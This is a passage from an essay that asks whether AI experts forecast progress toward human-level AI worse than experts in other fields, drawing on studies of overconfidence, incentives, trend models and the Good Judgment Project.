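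Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, argues that advisers deserve some of the blame for overconfident advice. In four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, he found that people were more overconfident when giving advice than when making judgements privately, even after the people they advised had punished them for it. He concluded that they were deliberately trying to look competent, rather than fooling themselves or trying to help. This is the most direct evidence that speakers exaggerate, because it compares advice with private judgements. It also suggests that holding forecasters to account for their mistakes may not be enough to stop them exaggerating, though nobody has run the experiment on AI researchers.

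Forecasters can also have a reason to exaggerate when the prize is for accuracy. LeCompte summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, in which forecasters who want to beat one another state extreme probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a machine has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and the one with the better Brier score will win a prize, with a coin toss if they tie. If both report 60%, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if one reports 70% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the machine arrives by 2040, which both think is 60% likely.

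- If both say 60%, each has a 50% chance of winning.
- If one says 61%, she wins whenever the machine arrives, so her chance rises to 60%.
- Her rival can do the same to her by saying 62%, and so on until both say 100%.
- Neither gains by backing down from 100%, because the more cautious forecaster wins only if the machine doesn't arrive, which has a 40% chance.

Both end up claiming to be certain of something they think is only somewhat likely. Reputations don't work exactly like this, but they come closer to it the more a field celebrates the one person who named the right year.

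There is some evidence that confidence is also rewarded outside the laboratory. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence* quotes an analysis of people making predictions, in which confidence was nearly three times as powerful as accuracy in gaining followers. That analysis didn't measure press attention, though, and none of these experiments tested what reporters choose to print. The best evidence about AI reporting is still anecdotal, such as the 1970 Life magazine article that printed a startling quotation Marvin Minsky denied.

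### Public statements and surveys

If optimistic people are more willing to speak publicly, the dates in public statements should be earlier than those in surveys. AI Impacts estimates a gap of less than a decade, which is small compared with the disagreement among individual forecasters, whose dates differ by about a century.

Some of the difference could also come from people interpreting the question differently. In Alexander Kruel's interviews, Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean processing information on roughly the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. AI Impacts points out that a brief survey would have led readers to misunderstand at least one of them.

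Forecasts seem to depend more on who is asked than on how they are asked, since AI Impacts estimates that choosing an optimistic group shifts forecasts by about two decades. In Armstrong's corrected figures, researchers working on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. The simplest explanation is that people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it. Something similar may happen in finance, where *Costly Financial Advice* suggests that people who think investing is as simple as buying a few index funds are less likely to become advisers. Asking students for their forecasts before they choose a speciality, and again ten years later, could show whether researchers start out optimistic or become so.

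These comparisons measure how early the dates are, not how sure the forecasters were.

A yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 overestimated progress. But the 421 people who answered a survey about the same year came close on several benchmarks and underestimated progress on others. We would expect this difference if optimists are more likely to volunteer predictions. However, the reviewer used a convenience sample, and the predictions and the survey covered different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

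### What James Martin had to sell

Notices at the end of Martin's 1989 column advertised seminars, with contacts in California and Britain, and an information service with quarterly updates from a software company in Massachusetts.

The column was good advertising for both, because managers who were worried by it could sign up for a seminar. Martin told PC Week readers that some uses of neurocomputers were likely to be "of major strategic importance in business", and that most people in business and information systems didn't seem to know much about them. He also asked who was taking advantage of the coming merger of television, publishing and computing, and who was "completely unaware" that it was happening.

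Martin therefore gained from making new technology sound important, but it is hard to see how he gained from the exact number of neurons. He also told readers that the machine wouldn't be able to do what a brain does, which would be an odd thing to say if he was only trying to impress them. His forecast failed because engineers didn't build the machine, and it would have failed even if he had had nothing to sell.

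### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people suspect a more personal motive. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine proposed that people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives, so they can hope it will save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau.

Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two matched closely. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

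Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted date. If the law held, most of the differences should have been close to zero, but only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero. That is about what chance would produce, since a ten-year window would contain 20% of the differences if they were spread evenly over fifty years.

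AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a later version of the data. Older people have fewer years left to live, so the law implies they should predict much shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation.

A weaker version of the law, that people expect AI within their lifetimes, is nearly impossible to test this way, because a thirty-year-old who predicts AI within twenty years fits it whatever her reasons.

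The near-zero correlation is also evidence against the idea that forecasters choose dates just late enough to avoid being proved wrong during their careers. A 30-year-old researcher retiring at 65 would need a date at least 35 years away, while a 60-year-old would need one only five years away. If many forecasters reasoned like this, older ones should again have given shorter waits.

Neither test rules out wishful thinking. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI wouldn't save anyone's life as directly as copying a mind might, so the law could still hold for Maes's forecasters. It suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

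### Company leaders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies have much more at stake than Martin did, but people who expect slower progress have interests too.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What he could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Investors, customers and staff for his company |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI (late 2024) | AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025 | The same for his company |
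| Rodney Brooks, roboticist (reviewed every January) | No robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048 | A reputation for seeing through hype |
| Nate Silver, statistician (2025) | AI will need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters | Continued demand for human forecasters like him |

A forecaster's interest in a prediction doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Musk's forecast looks wrong because 2025 ended without such an AI, not because he owns an AI company. A forecaster's interests can also conflict. Brooks has founded several robot companies, so a forecast of slow progress in robotics could drive away investors even if it attracts readers.

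Company leaders also see results from their own laboratories before anyone else. The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate may therefore have the best information, and ignoring them would mean losing it. Their reports about systems they have already built deserve more weight than their confidence about the next few years, because outsiders can eventually check those reports.

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* strongly suspects that the heads of technology companies keep moving their forecasts so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. Listing each leader's forecasts in date order could test this, but moving dates wouldn't prove a commercial motive. I. J. Good had no AI company to promote, and his central estimates were 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970.

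A better way to test sincerity is to compare what people say with what they do with their own money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) makes this comparison for financial advisers, whom people often accuse of recommending expensive funds to earn commissions. Most of the advisers invested their own savings the way they invested their clients', trading often and choosing expensive funds, so they seem to have believed their own bad advice. A similar study of AI executives could compare their forecasts with their personal investments and their companies' long-term contracts. A match would be good evidence that the executives meant what they said, but they could still be as wrong as the advisers.

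## Are AI experts worse forecasters than experts in other fields?

AI experts' forecasts look bad on their own, but they may look ordinary beside those of political analysts or engineers.

Fields are hard to compare fairly because some things are easier to predict than others. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that people who forecast sport or the weather may get better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters just because their subject is easier to predict. Calibration is a fairer comparison, because forecasters in a difficult field can still be well calibrated if they give wide enough ranges.

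### Weather forecasters and physicists

The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested whether its forecasters could also give good ranges for temperatures. Four forecasters in Denver, with an average of 26 years' experience, forecast the next high and low on each of their shifts between August 1972 and March 1973.

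Two weather forecasters gave temperature ranges they were 50% and 75% sure of. Each began with a temperature that he thought the real one was equally likely to be above or below, then split the upper and lower parts in the same way until he had the ends of his ranges. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the real temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. The ranges were also narrow enough to be useful. The 75% ranges averaged about 12°F wide, much narrower than ranges calculated from past weather records alone.

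The other two forecasters estimated the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width, either 5°F or 9°F. Murphy and Winkler (1974) reported in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* that these probabilities were considerably too high. In the quiz experiments, by contrast, people did better when they gave probabilities for set values than when they chose their own ranges. Only two forecasters used each method in Denver, so the difference may have come from the individuals rather than the methods.

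Physicists' ranges have been worse, although physics is much more orderly than the weather. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements of fundamental quantities such as the speed of light. Physicists publish each measurement with an estimate of its possible error, and later measurements with better instruments show how large the error was. The published estimates were consistently too small. Henrion and Fischhoff thought this was comparable to the overconfidence that psychologists had found in experiments.

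Measurement error is hard to estimate partly because a fault in an instrument can push every reading in the same direction. Suppose an instrument reads 3 units too high, and each reading also has a random error of about 10 units. Averaging 100 readings cuts the random error to about 1 unit, so a physicist might report a range of plus or minus 2, even though the average is about 3 units too high. More readings would narrow the range without removing the fault. Physicists have to judge how much to widen the range for faults they haven't found, and they have usually widened it too little.

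Particle physicists now usually require a result at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts before they announce a discovery. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million tries. They adopted this rule after too many weaker results failed to hold up. The rule allows for mistakes in their error estimates, though it doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

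### Political experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth and conflicts between states. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that for each question the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

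This let Tetlock compare the experts with random guessing, which gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and with simple rules, such as predicting more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules, according to Cato Unbound. More sophisticated statistical models did far better than the experts, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were also overconfident.

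Two accounts of the book disagree about whether fame or style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the best-known experts had the worst records. Collins reports that "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, did worse than "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Both could be true, since people with one big idea are probably more entertaining on television and so become better known.

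Tetlock thinks some readers have overstated his results. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says the original study didn't show that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. Very few of the longer forecasts had come due by 2005, so the study also didn't show that forecasting more than five years ahead was futile.

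By 2022 some of them had. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The scores below are averages over all three periods.

| Subject | Share of events that happened within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
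|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changed borders | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others, mainly because they were better at telling which countries would go ahead. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. All the groups were well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically about five percentage points from the real frequencies.

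This is the most encouraging evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead, but the test was easier than it sounds. Most countries didn't change, and 65% of the answers were zero. Only 15 of the 47 people who answered the nuclear questions were specialists, and most spent about an hour on some 60 judgements. The specialists could also compare Pakistan or North Korea with countries that had already built a bomb, whereas AI forecasters have no earlier case of human-level AI to learn from.

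Tetlock and colleagues also describe a mistake that could affect AI dates. People tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly chance adds up. If an event has a chance f of happening in each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 53% chance of happening within 25 years. This may help explain why, in the AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers who estimated probabilities for fixed years seemed to expect later dates than those who named a year.

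### Builders of railways and bridges

Planners of large projects also have a poor forecasting record. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. About nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Honest, unbiased forecasts should have been too low only about half the time.

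The planners gave single figures, so we can tell that their forecasts were optimistic but not whether their ranges would have been too narrow. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that many planners deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved, which would be a different problem from the planning fallacy. The researchers also found that forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years, so having many past projects to learn from didn't help much.

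### Forecasts of technology

Forecasts of other technologies are the closest comparison to forecasts of AI. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

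*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts came true. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the forecasts about widespread use of computers in business and satellites broadcasting directly into homes, and some of its worst to those about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener didn't give a probability for each item, but Muehlhauser worked out roughly how sure they were. The pair wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, calling them even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". At the upper end, that means odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely.

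If the forecasters put 90% on each item, their average Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considered a more charitable reading, in which they meant to give each innovation only a 65 to 90% chance, but they would still have been overconfident.

The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts varied widely by field. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no more than about 50% were right in any of the other eight fields. At 90% confidence, they were therefore only slightly overconfident about computers. Albright attributes the higher accuracy to the steady improvement in computing and communication, which people could already see in 1967.

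Looking for a steady trend is good advice, but people can't always tell which trends will last. The economist John Kay argued in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (1998) that someone who projected the progress of the time in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. That person would have expected too little only in electronics.

In a broader study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they couldn't explain why from their data. Of the nine features of past forecasts they examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked reliably affected accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the mixture of early and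 late dates in AI forecasts isn't unusual.

One of the researchers, Carie Mullins, had written a related report for the US Defense Department in 2012. Methods based on measured trends predicted timing better than people's opinions did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

These results suggest that people who forecast computing have done better than other technology forecasters, but they don't show that AI experts have. Kahn and Wiener's best computing forecasts were about machines and networks, and Arthur Samuel's successful forecasts were also about hardware.

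Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead, but concluded in his 2019 review that it was difficult to learn much from the old ones. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and someone could argue that a chess computer qualified. Most forecasters didn't say how confident they were, and hardly anyone had compared their forecasts with a simple alternative such as extending a trend. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from Mullins's team, but it had many of the same problems, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

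### Trend models against energy experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, avoided several of these problems. They compared experts' earlier ranges for the cost of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They then made forecasts with simple models, using only the data available in each starting year.

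Some of the models followed Moore's law, here meaning that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Others followed Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. If that percentage is 20%, seven doublings reduce the cost by almost 80%. A modeller can test either rule on old data and use the size of its errors to set the width of new forecast ranges. Few experts have enough scored forecasts of their own to do the same.

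Overall, the models' ranges contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to those costs. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This resembles the pattern in other fields. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of experts' technology forecasts often find them seriously overconfident.

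The energy experts were also too pessimistic about costs, which fell faster than they expected. Solar power is the best-known example. A researcher named Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that much in a decade. The same forecast sounds much less wild when expressed as a fall of about 15% a year.

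The models were also too pessimistic about almost every technology. In the abstract of Verdolini (2021), one of the study's researchers gives the likely reason that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. One change could therefore have lowered several costs at once, just as better language models raised several benchmark scores in 2022. Laura Diaz Anadon, another of the researchers, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies. The study is good evidence that these experts gave poor ranges, but weaker evidence that trend models always do better.

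Trend models should still be a useful check on forecasts of benchmark scores, since the median forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also no more accurate than the trend. But forecasters can't use these models to predict when human-level AI will arrive without knowing what level of some measurable quantity it requires. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors had the same problem.

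### Regular surroundings and quick feedback

The table compares experts' forecasting records in several fields, with the tournament's experts as the example from AI. The figures measure different things, so they don't give an exact ranking of the fields.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | How far ahead | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver weather forecasters | Temperatures | About a day | 75% ranges contained the truth 73% of the time |
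| Physicists | Physical constants | Until a better measurement | Error ranges consistently too narrow |
| Political experts | Elections, growth, conflicts | Mostly 1 to 5 years | Overconfident, slightly better than guessing |
| Nuclear-weapons specialists | New nuclear powers | 5 to 25 years | Probabilities about 5 points from real frequencies |
| Transport planners | Building costs | Length of the project | About 9 in 10 projects cost more than forecast |
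| Kahn and Wiener | 100 innovations | 33 years | At least 83% sure, about 45% right |
| Energy experts | Technology costs | Years | Ranges less reliable than those of trend models |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Four AI results | Up to 3 years | Gave 25% on average to what happened |

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation that fits many of these differences. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions only when the same visible signs are usually followed by the same outcomes, and when the experts have plenty of chances to learn those signs from prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these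 conditions hold.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because weather patterns recur and a forecaster learns by the next day whether the temperature fell within the predicted range. Physicists study things that are perfectly regular, such as the speed of light, but they may wait many years for a measurement that exposes a hidden fault in their instrument. Political experts deal with irregular events and get slow feedback. Transport planners can draw on many similar past projects, but the people who estimated a railway's cost may have moved on by the time it opens.

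A forecast of next year's score on an AI benchmark partly meets both conditions. Scores often follow a trend for a while, and the forecaster gets a clear answer within a year. But a new method can suddenly change the pace of improvement. And once systems get nearly everything right, researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one, so the forecaster has to start again with unfamiliar problems.

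AI experts also get very little practice at forecasting. Imagine an AI researcher who forecasts ten benchmark scores a year, giving a 90% range for each, and whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Even if the questions are independent, she has a 38% chance of getting eight or more right in her first year, which would give her little reason to think her ranges are too narrow. A Denver weather forecaster could make ten temperature forecasts in a week, so the same mistake would be hard to miss after a few months.

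Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive meets neither condition. It has never arrived before, so nobody knows which signs come shortly before it. Forecasters get feedback only once, perhaps decades later, when it is too late to improve. Forecasting benchmark results gives them some practice, but Epoch AI's survey suggested that this may not help much with predicting the date.

AI experts therefore don't seem unusually bad at forecasting compared with people in similar conditions. Their ranges have been too narrow, but so have those of physicists and energy experts. Weather forecasters do much better, but they have advantages that no AI researcher has. A proper ranking would require a study in which experts in each field answered questions of similar difficulty over the same period, and none of these studies did that.

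### What the Good Judgment Project achieved

If experts are overconfident because they get too little practice, training and regular scoring should help. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. The project was part of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock said the aim was to find out how close political forecasting could get to the point where it can't be improved.

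Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a training course that lasted less than an hour and taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.

The volunteers were also much better calibrated than Tetlock's earlier experts. Don Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that the volunteers were overconfident by only about three percentage points. Training reduced their overconfidence further, and working in teams made forecasts more accurate. The project's organisers put the most accurate 2% of volunteers into teams of superforecasters, who mostly kept their lead in later years, so luck can't explain all of their success.

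Pooling forecasts also helped, because of how the Brier score works. If one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is better because lower scores are better. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event hadn't happened. The average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

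The average of several forecasts is sometimes too cautious. Suppose events of a certain kind usually happen 10% of the time, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nearly four. Someone with both pieces would estimate about 62%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 30%. The project's statisticians therefore moved their pooled forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

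Making the pooled forecast more extreme could make it more overconfident in AI. Researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so ten who agree may have little more evidence than one. Pooling cancels errors in different directions, but it can't fix a mistake the researchers share, such as expecting too little of language models in 2022.

It is hard to say how far into the future these gains extend, because most of the project's questions looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a version of Muehlhauser's 2019 review with fuller notes, describes an unpublished chart of accuracy by time left before a question closed. About a year before closing, ordinary volunteers were roughly no better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were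 about as accurate a year ahead as they were four months ahead.

Muehlhauser thought this was at least consistent with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. But 20 or 30 years is a large extrapolation from a one-year result. In 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious ones and a few lucky hits. His later results on nuclear powers weaken that claim, but only for a slow-moving subject with few plausible candidates.

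Skill at forecasting politics doesn't automatically carry over to AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave even lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI results that occurred. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups also disagreed about the long-term dangers of AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

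Muehlhauser writes that to learn how well any of these methods works over long periods, researchers would have to test several of them on many precise questions and then wait at least ten years for the answers.
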